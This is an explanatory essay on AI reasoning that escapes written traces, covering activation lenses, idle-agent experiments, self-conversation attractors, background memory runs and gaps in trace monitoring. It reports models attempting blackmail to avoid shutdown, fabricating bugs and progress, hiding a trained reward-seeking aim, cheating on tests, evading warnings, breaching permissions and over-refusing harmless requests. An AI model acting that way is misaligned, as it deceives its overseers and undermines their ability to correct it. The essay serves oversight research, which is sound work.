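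Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so reading the trace may reveal less of what a model is doing. Lindsey (2026) argued on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that this makes it more urgent for Anthropic to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. One obstacle is the computation required. A natural language autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens about every activation it reads, which Anthropic considers impractical for large-scale monitoring while a model is training.

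### Unwritten thoughts that change behaviour

Researchers can use the J-lens to change an activation as well as read it. They can remove a word's direction or swap it for another word's, then run the rest of the network and see what the model writes. *Verbalizable Representations* applies this to a simulation in which a company's AI assistant learns from emails that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. As Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, words such as "leverage" and "blackmail" appeared in the lens, along with "fake" and "fictional".

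The researchers deleted the directions for 28 words and word fragments that suggest a test, and ran each of six versions of the scenario 30 times. The share of runs in which Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 runs. In most runs, the model still refused because it considered blackmail wrong, so recognising the test was only one reason for its good behaviour. But this recognition did affect its behaviour, even though in some runs the model never mentioned it.

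Other cases come from audits of models before release. Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a program and decided to invent one. The word "panic" appeared in the lens when the model changed course, and "fake" appeared as it wrote "add", before it mentioned any deception in its text. Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The lens showed "fake" and "injection", but the model didn't mention the results in its reply and reported imaginary research progress instead.

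All of these thoughts are closely related to the task. Someone who notices the invigilator during an exam isn't answering a question at that moment but is still thinking about the exam. Similarly, a suspicion that the emails are fake is relevant to how to answer them, and a model about to fabricate a bug has to represent the fabrication somewhere.

A better candidate for undirected computation comes from a model that researchers had trained to please the scoring systems used in AI training. It had also learned to conceal this aim. The model believed the scoring systems had odd preferences, such as chocolate in every recipe. When the researchers asked it ordinary questions, such as "What is 17 times 23?", the words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens at the start of its answers. They never appeared in a similar model without the hidden aim. The words were irrelevant to the multiplication,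 nobody had requested them, and the model didn't write them. However, they appeared only because researchers had trained the aim into the model, and they aren't known to have affected the arithmetic.

### Answers settled before the text ends

The trace can also contain reasoning written after the answer is already available. Baherwani and colleagues call this performative reasoning. They cite a 2026 study in which Boppana and colleagues could decode a model's final answer from its activations far earlier in the chain of thought than a monitor could detect it from the text.

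Suppose an agent's activations point to supplier A after three lines, but it writes another 20 lines comparing prices before it announces A. An overseer might be reassured by what looks like careful deliberation. But the agent could be looking for reasons to support a choice it had already made. Nieuwenstein and colleagues suspect that people do the same when they deliberate after reading about flats and cars.

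Decoding an answer early doesn't prove that the later reasoning had no effect. The activations may contain only a first guess that the remaining lines could overturn, and even if the guess survives, the model may have used those lines to check it. To find out, an investigator could double supplier A's price in line ten and let the model continue. If the model still chooses A, the comparison probably didn't affect its choice. If it switches to B, the later text mattered, even though the early activations had predicted A.

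This mismatch is more a failure of faithfulness than of coverage, since the trace contains too much reasoning. It isn't undirected computation, because both the text and the activations concern the choice of supplier.

### Whether to expect undirected computation

As with latent models, the main reason to doubt that ordinary networks do much undirected computation is that training doesn't reward it.

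Measurements also suggest that models have little room to think about one thing while writing another. According to *Verbalizable Representations*, about 25 J-lens words are typically active at a time. When a model read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared in the lens at any comma, and only one or two in any single layer. When a list switched from animals to colours, the animals disappeared from the lens within a few words. A model could hold two simple concepts at once when asked, but it had trouble doing a multi-step sum while holding another concept.

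These words account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. The researchers found that the rest is mostly grammar and bookkeeping rather than daydreams. But their lens can miss a concept that has no single-token name. It probably missed some other content too, because an improved version by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reveals intermediate steps more reliably.

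A network benefits from computing things before it needs them. When Sonnet 4.5 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "night", the lens showed "fight" before the model had begun the second line. Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also influenced the word before it. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, the lens showed words such as "dangerous" before the end of the user's message. A network that prepares for many possible continuations will often prepare for some that don't occur. This unused preparation can look like mind-wandering, although preparing is useful on average.

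Networks also keep information that the current task doesn't use. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in a particular language, which the text never named, and exchanged that language's direction for another's while the model read the question. The lens showed the language's name about equally often in every task, but the exchange affected only some of them:

| Task with a Spanish passage | Result after exchanging "Spanish" for "French" |
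|---|---|
| Name the language | The model answers "French" |
| Name a famous author in that language | Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Still correct |
| Continue the passage | Still fluent Spanish |

When the model continued the passage, the word "Spanish" was present but had no detectable effect. Keeping it active probably takes few resources, and switching it off whenever it isn't needed might take more. The same reasoning would explain why "reward" and "bias" were present during a multiplication. Training had made them useful for recipes, and nothing in training led the model to suppress them elsewhere.

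Unrelated content could also arise by accident if each neuron, the smallest unit of a network, served several purposes at once. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This kind of accident therefore looks rare, but different neurons could still carry unrelated concepts side by side.

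By-products of this kind are probably common. A train of thought that moves from one unrelated idea to the next is much less likely in an ordinary transformer, because each idea would have to build on the last, and results from late layers can't return to early ones without being written down. Undirected content in such a model should resemble a tune stuck in someone's head more than a daydream. Models that feed their vectors back don't have this restriction.

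### Separating a by-product from a thought

The language experiment suggests how to test whether unrelated content matters. Suppose an investigator has a model translate several hundred invoices that don't mention chess and finds chess terms in the lens anyway. The investigator would first need to confirm that the terms are really there, using a second tool and a comparison model that doesn't show them.

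The investigator would then replace chess with another unrelated topic, such as gardening, in the layers where chess appears, and repeat the translations. In other runs, they would make equally large changes in random directions, because any damage to the activations might make the translations worse. If neither kind of change affects the translations or the model's other actions, chess was a by-product. If the output changes in a way that fits the new topic, as when "Spanish" became "French" and García Márquez became Hugo, the content was influencing behaviour.

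A negative result would apply only to that task. "Spanish" had no effect while the model continued the passage, but it determined the answer once someone asked for an author. The investigator should therefore also follow each translation with requests that the content might affect, such as recommending a hobby or choosing the next job from a list.

Detecting rare effects takes many runs. Suppose deleting the chess content led to a harmful action in 1% of translations, and the model never took a harmful action otherwise. An investigator who ran 180 translations, as many as in the blackmail experiment, would have about a one in six chance of seeing no harmful action. With 300 translations, that chance would fall to about 5%.

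## Agents left running without a task

Undirected computation is much easier to observe in an agent that has no task than in a model that is translating a text. The agent writes it down, while finding an unrelated thought in the middle of a translation takes special instruments and hundreds of runs. In an *idle loop*, a program keeps calling the model and adds each reply to the next prompt. A log records what the model writes when nobody has asked for anything in particular.

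### Ten cycles with nothing to do

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models in a loop of this kind. Each cycle had three steps:

1. The program called the model with its earlier messages and reasoning, and with a system prompt that included "You have no external task and can do what you want".
2. The model could write, read, search and delete notes in a memory that lasted from one cycle to the next. It could also message a human operator, who replied but did not start conversations. It couldn't run code or act outside the loop.
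3. The model finished with a reflection and a plan, and the program fed this text into the next cycle.

Each model did three runs of ten cycles, and Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven runs, the agent gave itself a project. One o3 agent started with ant colonies and invented a routing algorithm in which simulated ants also leave "negative pheromones" as warnings. It wrote a program to test the idea but couldn't run it, so it worked through the code in text and found four bugs.

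In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. A Gemini agent predicted that its first action in the ninth cycle would be to message the operator, but it read its own notes instead. In the other seven runs, the agent theorised about its own nature. One Claude Opus agent began with the puzzle of whether a ship stays the same ship when its owners replace every plank, and later concluded that its own existence had meaning because it was finite.

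| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Theories about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Three of the six models followed the same pattern in all three runs. If each run's pattern had been drawn at random in the overall proportions seen here, three or more models would have been this consistent only about 3% of the time. The pattern therefore probably depends on the model, but three runs per model are too few to tell how strongly. Szeider also used settings that make word choices less random than usual, which may have made repeated runs more alike, though Grok had the least random setting and still followed a different pattern in each run.

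The operator may have influenced the results too. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator replied that the point was to observe "what emerges" when an agent is free to investigate. The agent then chose emergence as its first topic. The Claude and Gemini models, which never took up a project, averaged 5 to 8 messages to the operator per run, while the other three averaged 0.7 to 2.3. Models inclined to philosophy may send more messages, or the conversations may have made them more philosophical.

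### Two copies of Claude in conversation

Anthropic saw a much narrower range of topics in 2025, when it connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and gave them minimal instructions such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and wrote in spiritual language, and by turn 30 of most conversations the copies were discussing themes such as cosmic unity. Many conversations included Sanskrit, strings of emojis or blank space to represent silence. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per conversation, and one contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

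Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a state that a process tends to reach from many starting points. Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

The model also reached the bliss state in automated safety tests that gave it a task or a role, doing so within 50 turns in about 13% of conversations. In one conversation, where an auditor was trying to elicit dangerous behaviour, the model began by planning a covert network with cryptocurrency laundering and ended with Buddhist verse. These conversations are closer to human mind-wandering than the free conversations are, because the model had a task to drift away from.

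Anthropic repeated the experiment with seven models for its report on Claude Mythos Preview, and *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises the results. The bliss state appeared in 32% of Opus 4.1's conversations but disappeared in the later models tested. Opus 4.6 talked most often about whether it was merely performing, and 57% of its conversations dwindled to single emojis. 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the two copies couldn't stop talking.

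Models from other companies have attractors too. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had seven models talk to copies of themselves for 60 messages. Four of the models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) reached spiritual or symbolic exchanges in the first half and stayed there.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the experiments that *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes. It designed procedures and kept releasing new versions of them. When the experimenter asked it to talk about climbing, the two copies of the model offered each other training plans, then discussed how gyms grade routes, and finally repeated "Grades are local" and "Different gym, different scale" to each other indefinitely.

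Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, measured this tendency in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. They converted each message into a vector and found that debates between copies of the same model ended in a region distinct to that model. The distance to the nearest other model's region was greater than the spread within it. This held when they replaced the supporter and opponent with two neutral discussants, and selected debates ended in similar places when repeated. The models had assigned topics, so they weren't running without a task, but the result shows that a model can drift towards its own habits even when it has a subject.

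### Free time with something to work on

The agents in these experiments had little to do except write. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) instead gave agents a folder of realistic records from a public service, such as a hospital's staffing plans or a city's budget proposals. The records contained problems the agents could solve. Agents could read and write files, or finish whenever they liked. Ten models did 2,400 runs of up to 50 turns each. In three quarters of the runs, the agents received no task, only an instruction such as "Do what you want."

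The agents produced hardly any philosophy. Across all runs, they spent 6.2% of turns on reflection and 27.3% rereading files. In 80.3% of the runs without a task, the agent wrote no file and continued until it reached the limit. Only 18.7% of the runs without a task produced a document or a self-chosen task, compared with 86.0% of runs in which the agent had to write a summary. In about a third of the runs without a task, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, but it had no way to ask for one.

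Claude Sonnet 4 was tested in both this study and Szeider's. It investigated itself in all three runs of Szeider's loop, but when given a folder of records, it typically read each file once, wrote a summary and stopped. So a model's behaviour in one idle loop is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. Most of the ten models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger agents might use the same freedom more productively.

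The AI Village, a public experiment run by the research group AI Digest, gives stronger agents their own computers, internet access and a group chat. According to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, it has grown to 27 agents that run for eight hours a day, and every few weeks they may choose their own goals. AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) reports that in one such week they made generative art, news digests and NASA bots. They also kept reporting faults in the platform that were mostly their own mistakes with its interface. AI Village describes these events as "existence proofs", which is fair: they show what agents can do with free time, but not how often or why. (Some other public experiments don't involve free time at all. Fortune (2026) reported on simulated societies of ten agents each, but the designers had built in laws, scarcity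 and voting.)

### Why one topic and not another

Prompt wording affects how often a behaviour occurs. Kozachek and Srivastava reworded their instructions for two models, a small Qwen model and a small Llama model. When told "Do what you want," the Qwen model wrote that it needed an instruction. It did this in 60% of runs on one set of records, compared with 0% under one paraphrase and 100% under another. Across the different wordings, though, the Qwen model still mostly reread files, and the Llama model still produced files with no useful content.

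Explicit instructions didn't stop GPT-5.2 from designing systems either. The experimenter in *models have some pretty funny attractor states* told it not to design systems, frameworks or decision trees and to talk "like a person would". The model began with ordinary conversation about busy people who feel unsatisfied, but by turn 22 it had produced a branching decision procedure.

Szeider used only one prompt, and it may have encouraged introspection. It described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" that exists in cycles, and called its last response in each cycle "a private note to yourself". Having little else to examine is probably not enough to cause introspection by itself, because Kozachek and Srivastava's agents reflected even less in a nearly empty folder than in a full one, about two turns per run compared with three.

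Szeider didn't vary the memory format either, although stored notes could easily keep an agent on the topic it happened to start with. AI Digest seems to have expected this. When it let its agents choose goals again in December 2025, it asked them to pick something entirely new and record that in their memories. A proper control would run the same loop with the memory erased after each cycle, or with notes from a different agent.

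Feedback can explain why conversations become so extreme. *The Claude Bliss Attractor* argues that a bias too slight to notice in one reply grows out of control when a model keeps building on its own output. Suppose each turn makes spiritual language 10% more frequent. After 7 turns it is about twice as frequent as at the start, and after 30 turns about 17 times as frequent. Ko and Geiping's debates between different models fit this explanation, because each model moved towards the region where its partner usually ended up. GPT-4.1 nano moved easily, while Claude Haiku mostly drew its partners towards its own region.

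Habits from training can explain why feedback amplifies one bias rather than another. The clearest evidence comes from OLMo, an open model with published versions from different points in its training. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* reports five conversations between copies of each version. At one point in the stage that teaches the model to imitate good answers, all five ended with the copies repeating the same polite offers of help word for word. After a later stage based on preferences between answers, the conversations included programming tutorials and fantasy stories. Late in reinforcement learning, four of five consisted of meditative phrases. Five conversations per version is a small sample, but the differences are large. End states also changed across successive Claude models, as one would expect if training causes them.

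The bliss state could also reflect a *stable preference*, meaning that Claude steers conversations there because it favours that outcome. When Anthropic showed Opus 4 transcripts of its conversations, the model described the states in them as positive and joyous, but this doesn't show that it had steered towards them. Anthropic also ran conversations that either copy could end at any time. These conversations ended after about 7 turns, after the copies had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, and usually didn't reach the bliss state. This is strong evidence against a preference for the end state, since the copies could have continued. A preference for discussing consciousness remains possible, because they did so in both versions.

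The best explanation so far is that training gives a model slight biases, and feedback exaggerates them for as long as the program keeps the conversation going. This explanation fits the self-conversations better than it fits Szeider's loop, where the prompt, the memory and the operator could each have contributed.

### How this compares with a wandering mind

Psychologists who study off-task thought in people ask whether it occurs, what it is about, whether the person can report it and whether it changes behaviour. The first two questions are easy to answer for an agent left running without a task, because researchers can read the text it produces. But some of this activity may not be undirected, since an instruction to explore freely is arguably a task.

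The conversations narrow until they repeat a phrase or an emoji, which is more like rumination than mind-wandering as Christoff and colleagues define it. Szeider's ant project ranged more widely, moving from biology to network design to reinforcement learning, but the agent was following a plan, which is also a constraint.

Models' reports on such episodes are poor evidence of what happened during the runs, because they vary with which model is answering and which text it has just read. Szeider had each of the six models take over all 18 histories and rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (as rich as a person's). With their own histories, GPT-5, o3 and Grok gave a rating of 1, while Gemini and Sonnet averaged 8.3. But Grok averaged 9.3 when it took over Sonnet's histories.

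Questions about a model's state can also produce the patterns they are meant to detect. *Mapping LLM attractor states* grouped DeepSeek-V3's conversations by the model's answers to such a question, and a critic pointed out that the groups might disappear if the question changed.

### Whether idle conversation changes later answers

The best evidence that it does comes from Lopez-Sola and colleagues. They put a finished self-conversation before a new question, as if the model had just had it, and compared the model's answers with those it gave without the conversation. The questions came from two surveys of beliefs about the world and a set of 300 harmful requests.

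After the conversation, the models described the world as better, safer, more interesting and more alive. The opening instruction might have caused this, so Lopez-Sola and colleagues also tested it alone. The full conversation changed more of the models' answers than the instruction did.

The models also responded safely to more of the harmful requests. The improvement was large for Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, modest for Grok 4.3 and marginal for GPT-4.1 nano. Most of the models improved without refusing everything, but after an idle conversation Grok refused about six times as many harmless requests as before, which would have made it less helpful for ordinary work.

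The topic of the conversation may not matter much. Conversations that reached the bliss state were associated with larger safety gains, but they came mostly from different models than the other conversations. DeepSeek also became harder to misuse after a conversation about arithmetic. Perhaps any long, calm exchange before a harmful request has some of this effect. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found a different carry-over effect, with models showing more self-awareness in later, unrelated puzzles after focusing on their own processing. However, the researchers had told the models what to focus on, so the earlier activity was directed.

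These effects require the earlier text to remain in the prompt or in a memory that the agent reads, so deleting the text removes them. An operator can test for them by running the same request with and without the idle transcript. The tests so far used surveys and single requests, so they don't show how hours of idling would affect a long job that follows, such as a week of programming.

### Overseeing an agent that has nothing to do

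An overseer doesn't need access to an idle agent's activations to read what it writes, but it is hard to know what to object to. If an agent told to repair a calendar opens the payroll records, a monitor can flag this because the repair doesn't require it. If the agent was told "Do what you want", opening those records is as relevant as anything else it might do.

A monitor can still apply rules that don't depend on a task. Kozachek and Srivastava checked whether agents tested the limits of their environment and whether the files they wrote contradicted the records. Limit-testing was rare and mostly harmless, but agents did it more in the nearly empty folder (0.87 turns per run) than in the full ones (0.34). These rates depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a file that contradicted the records in 13.3% of its runs without a task. A staff member who trusted such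 a file could pass on a wrong budget figure.

In Szeider's 18 runs, no agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond the end of the session. This is only mildly reassuring, because even if 15% of such runs contained a request of this kind, a sample of 18 would have about a 5% chance of including none. The agents also had few tools to do anything more ambitious.

The volume of text is another problem. Szeider's ten-cycle runs averaged between 45,000 and 83,000 characters of responses each, depending on the model. The AI Village's 27 agents work a total of 216 hours a day. An automated monitor can read all of this, but a change of direction may take up two lines among hours of repetition, and the agent has no assigned task for the monitor to compare it with.

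The text also does not reliably explain why an agent chose a topic. When the Gemini agent's prediction failed, it wrote that it had "felt a strong internal pull" to return to its core identity before acting. Like the shoppers' reasons for choosing a pair of stockings, this explanation sounds plausible but may have nothing to do with the cause. Reading stored notes is also the obvious first step for any agent that restarts with a memory.

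An overseer with the full log can look for the cause by experiment. To find out why the agent chose emergence, for example, they could replace "what emerges" with "what happens" in the operator's message and let the agent continue 50 times from each version. If it chose emergence about equally often with both, the operator's wording probably wasn't the reason.

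## Background computation between requests

Commercial agents also run when nobody is talking to them. Unlike an agent in an idle loop, they usually have a task, such as studying a document the user may soon ask about, tidying their notes, or checking email for something that needs doing. A program starts each of these *background runs* on a schedule or in response to an event.

### Working on a problem before the question arrives

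Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, tested a simple version of this. They noticed that a prompt often combines a new question with a context the system already had, such as a long document or a company's code. Normally, the model sees both together and does all its reasoning while the user waits. They split the work up:

1. Between requests, the model receives only the context, with instructions to draw inferences from it and predict what the user might ask.
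2. It writes the results into a block of notes, which it can revise several times.
3. When the question arrives, the model reads it alongside the notes and answers with far fewer tokens of reasoning.

The ordinary method is T_B(q, c) → a, where the model uses a budget of B tokens to produce an answer a from a question q and a context c. The new method first rewrites the context, S(c) → c′, and then produces the answer from the question and the rewritten context, T_b(q, c′) → a, with b much smaller than B.

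One of the competition problems shows how this can work. Alice and Bob take turns removing 1 or 4 counters from a stack of n. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The model is later asked for how many values of n up to 2,024 Bob can guarantee a win. Before seeing that question, it could work out that Bob wins exactly when n leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 after division by 5. With this in its notes, it only has to count the cases: 404 + 405 = 809.

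Lin and colleagues split 7,500 school mathematics problems and 60 competition problems in this way. With notes, the models typically needed about a fifth as many tokens at answer time to reach the same accuracy, though OpenAI's o1 gained little. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on the school problems and 18% on the competition problems, but five sets of notes written in parallel generally worked better than ten. When the models had plenty of tokens for answering school problems, they did slightly better without notes, perhaps because the notes contained distracting material.

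Preparation shortens the user's wait but doesn't necessarily reduce the total work. Lin and colleagues counted each answer-time token as ten times as expensive as a background token, because fast responses cost more to provide. By this measure, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5 when ten questions shared a context, but preparation was less cost-effective when there were few questions. It helped most when the question was easy to predict from the context. In a test on software projects, it saved at most about a third of the answer-time tokens, and agents with large token budgets did better without it.

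Reusing saved notes reduces computation but makes the trace less informative. On the school problems, the researchers used five prompts for the answering model. In four, they told it not to recompute anything already in the notes, and only in the wordiest did they tell it to check the notes first. They instructed the background model to consider the possible conclusions if it was uncertain and then "state the most likely new facts", so a guess could reach the answering model as a fact. In these experiments, a reader could still find the notes in the prompt, but the notes contain only the reasoning that the background run saved.

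### Rewriting an agent's memory

Anthropic and OpenAI both call background runs that reorganise memory "dreaming". According to Anthropic's developer guide *Using agent memory*, an agent starts each session afresh by default. To carry information over, a developer can attach a memory store, which is a folder of text files that the agent reads and edits. Over many sessions, the folder fills up with duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries.

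Anthropic's guide *Dreams* describes how a dream cleans up a memory store. The developer's program starts the dream and specifies the store and 1 to 100 past sessions. It can also add instructions, such as to focus on coding style. The model then merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds "new insights". This typically takes a few minutes to a few hours. The model writes the result to a new store and leaves the old one unchanged, so the developer can compare the two and discard the new one if necessary.

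Anthropic's product announcement *New in Claude Managed Agents* (May 2026) describes dreaming as a scheduled process that can update memory automatically, without developers reviewing the changes. It also reports that agents at Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, completed about six times as many tasks with dreaming. The result is Harvey's own, and the announcement gives no details of the test, so it shows little about how much dreaming usually helps.

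OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes ChatGPT's version as a background process that draws on many past chats to keep the memory current, without any action from the user. It might change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. OpenAI introduced a first version in April 2025 and a much more capable one in June 2026. Users can read and correct a summary of the updated memory, but OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that the summary may omit details, and that the list of sources under a personalised reply "may not show every factor that shaped a response".

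### Agents that look for work

In September 2026, OpenAI launched *dots*, always-on agents that run on Astra and have their own cloud computers and browsers. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot starts with context from the user's ChatGPT memory and can continue a project between conversations. The user decides what it may do on its own and can pause it at any time. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* that dots also review connected apps and run scheduled checks. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that OpenAI made dots available to more subscribers in early December.

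*Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026), a blog post for a company that sells its own workplace assistant, repeats an example from OpenAI's announcement. An early tester's agent, called a dot, noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he approved. When a dot looks for such opportunities in the background, its tools can read the connected apps but can't send or delete anything. What it learns can still affect its later actions.

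Dots have a setting that guides how long they work, so OpenAI tested whether Astra behaves worse with more time. It gave the model simulated time budgets from 4 minutes to one year, along with a clock and a way to wait. The model tried to get around a warning in 17.2% of runs with the shortest budget and 15.0% with the longest. More time doesn't seem to have made such attempts more likely, although OpenAI cautions that the model may have engaged less with the unusual one-year setting.

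A long history of earlier work appears to be a bigger problem. OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks in the same environment, often changing what they were allowed to do without telling them. Reviewers flagged 8.6% of runs with seven tasks and 19.7% of runs with twelve. They found no severe breaches. The violations included moving information between unrelated tasks and editing a shared document. If each task had the same independent risk, going from seven tasks to twelve would raise the rate only to about 14%. So the risk per task may grow as the history gets longer, but two figures are not enough to be confident of this.

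### Preparation and open-ended reflection

The table compares the four systems.

| System | What starts a run | What the model reads | What the run leaves behind | What people can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep-time compute | The researchers' program | A context without its question | Notes for later answers | The notes |
| Dreams for Claude agents | The developer's program, on request or on a schedule | A memory store and up to 100 past sessions | A new memory store | Both stores and a transcript of the run |
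| ChatGPT's dreaming | OpenAI's system, automatically | Past chats | An updated memory | For users, a summary and a partial list of sources |
| Dots | A user's goal, a scheduled check or time between conversations | Connected apps and ChatGPT memory | Drafts, suggestions and progress on projects | For users, the dot's work |

All four do directed preparation, because the model has instructions to make some later request easier. Dots are the closest to a borderline case because they decide for themselves what might be useful, but searching a user's email for unpaid work is still more like an assistant's job than undirected thought.

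The best-known design for open-ended reflection is still the one Gwern proposed in *LLM Daydreaming*. A background process would pick two concepts at random from memory, one model would search for a surprising connection between them, and another would assess whether the result was worth saving. Gwern expected most pairs to produce nothing useful, so each useful idea would take a lot of computation. Gwern described this explicit mind-wandering module but did not build or test it. A fair test would give two agents the same amount of computation, one to explore random pairs and the other for directed preparation, then compare how often each agent's notes proved useful.

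Even in Gwern's design, the model has an instruction to find connections. Only the choice of topic is undirected.

### A decision made the night before

Directed background runs can still leave an overseer without the reason for an action. Suppose a factory's AI purchasing agent does a background run at 2 a.m., reading 40 past sessions and the day's email. In its trace, it notes that a supplier called Harlow has delivered late three times this year, but that a port strike caused two of the delays. It then finds an email from a saleswoman at Brandt, a rival supplier, claiming that Harlow is about to lose its warehouse. The agent can't confirm this but decides not to take the risk. It saves a one-line note, "Use Brandt, not Harlow, for urgent orders," which leaves out the reason.

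At 10 a.m., an engineer asks for 400 valves by Friday. The agent starts a new trace and writes that the order is urgent, that according to its notes it should use Brandt for urgent orders, and that Brandt can deliver on Thursday. It orders from Brandt and pays €1,900 more than Harlow would have charged.

Both traces are faithful. The agent weighed those considerations at night, and in the morning it chose Brandt because of the note. But the morning trace has poor coverage, because it leaves out the email that led to the choice. To a monitor, the morning trace looks like an agent following company policy, and the 2 a.m. trace looks like a cautious note with no purchase to object to. Someone has to read both traces, and know that they belong together, to see that a competitor's unverified claim cost the company €1,900.

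In this case, the agent wrote down all of the missing reasoning, but in a different file. This is much easier to fix than reasoning hidden in activations. It's also easy to overlook, because neither trace seems to have a gap.

The reason can become harder to find over time. Anthropic lists "workflows that agents converge on" among the patterns that dreaming extracts. After a month of urgent orders placed with Brandt, a dream could reasonably replace the first note with one that describes Brandt as the company's established supplier. The 30 orders supporting the new note would all have resulted from the first one.

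OpenAI tested something similar to the first half of this story by giving dots misleading hints that encouraged unsupported conclusions. It found no misaligned behaviour in 151 tasks, which is encouraging, though the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. The test measures whether a dot checks the underlying evidence when a hint is misleading. The purchasing agent's problem in the morning is different, because its note contains no sign that there is anything to check.

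### Linking notes to the runs that wrote them

To restore coverage, an overseer needs to trace the action to the run that produced the reason for it. Anthropic's memory system provides most of the links. Its audit log shows which agent and session a memory came from, according to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*. Each session's log also records when the agent opens a memory file. An investigator could therefore start from the valve order, find the note the agent had read, look up the session that wrote it, and find the saleswoman's email in that session's transcript. If the session was a dream, Anthropic archives the transcript instead of deleting it.

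Attempts to trace a memory to its source can fail at several points. Anthropic guarantees to keep each old version of a memory for only 30 days, although it keeps recent versions of memories still in use for longer. The session named in the record may also have been deleted, according to Anthropic's technical reference *Memory Versions*, which would leave the investigator with only an identification number. Merging notes makes tracing harder too, because the record of who wrote the combined note identifies the run that merged them, and the investigator has to search that run's transcript for the origins of the earlier notes.

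To keep the links intact, the company must store transcripts that may contain private emails for as long as any note based on them is in use, which conflicts with deleting personal data promptly. Reading the transcripts also takes a lot of computation. If an agent dreams every night over 100 sessions of 20,000 tokens each, its memory after 30 nights depends on as many as 3,000 sessions, or 60 million tokens. A monitor can avoid reading most of these tokens by following only the notes that the agent used. But if a decision used four notes, and each came from a separate 50,000-token transcript, the monitor still has to read 200,000 tokens to check an order whose own trace may be a few hundred tokens long.

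Saving the reason with the conclusion would take far fewer resources. The agent could have written, "Use Brandt, not Harlow, for urgent orders. Brandt's saleswoman says Harlow may lose its warehouse; unconfirmed." The extra sentence adds perhaps 20 tokens, and it might well have led the agent to phone Harlow before paying more. But the note contains only the reason the agent chose to give, so an auditor should compare a sample of notes with the full transcripts.

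A developer could also require the agent to reopen the original run before any expensive or irreversible action. This would slow down some of the requests that the background run was supposed to speed up, but the delay seems reasonable before a large payment. Having a person review new memories before they take effect is of limited use unless the reviewer can see the reasons for them, because a memory like "Use Brandt, not Harlow, for urgent orders" looks harmless by itself.

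### Incubation with a log

Psychologists still disagree about whether people do hidden work on a problem during a break. The operator of an AI agent can settle the equivalent question by checking whether the model ran. If no program called the model overnight, it did no work on the problem, and a better answer in the morning must have another explanation, such as a different prompt or random sampling. If the model did run, the operator can read the log to see whether the run concerned the problem.

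To test whether the overnight work helped, the operator can also delete the notes and ask the question again. Lin and colleagues made much the same comparison by testing the same models with and without notes. In the purchasing example, the operator could remove the line about Brandt from a copy of the agent's memory and repeat the engineer's request using that copy. If the agent then orders from Harlow, the line about Brandt caused the original choice.

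The experiment did not equalise total working time, as a good incubation study would. The models had equal budgets at answer time, but those with notes had also done extra work beforehand. The results show that a model can usefully do some of its work early, but they do not establish that the interval is a better time to do it, as the stories about Kekulé and Poincaré suggest it is for people.

While a person's brain changes during a break in ways nobody can list, the weights in the systems described here stay the same. The model starts the next session from text, so the overnight run can influence the morning session only through what it saved. Someone who reads every new note has therefore seen everything that carried over. This would not be true if a product stored activations from the background run and loaded them the next day. The log also omits any reason for preferring Brandt that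 the agent never wrote down.

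## What monitors catch by reading the trace

Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program, and the agent cheats by making the program print the expected test results. A monitor that reads the agent's trace can catch this only if the agent writes down the relevant reasoning, what it writes is true, and the monitor notices. If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the chance of catching the cheating is

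0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684

or about 68%. A perfect monitor would raise it only to 72%, since no monitor can read reasoning that the agent left out or misstated. If everything the agent wrote were true, the same imperfect monitor would catch 85.5%.

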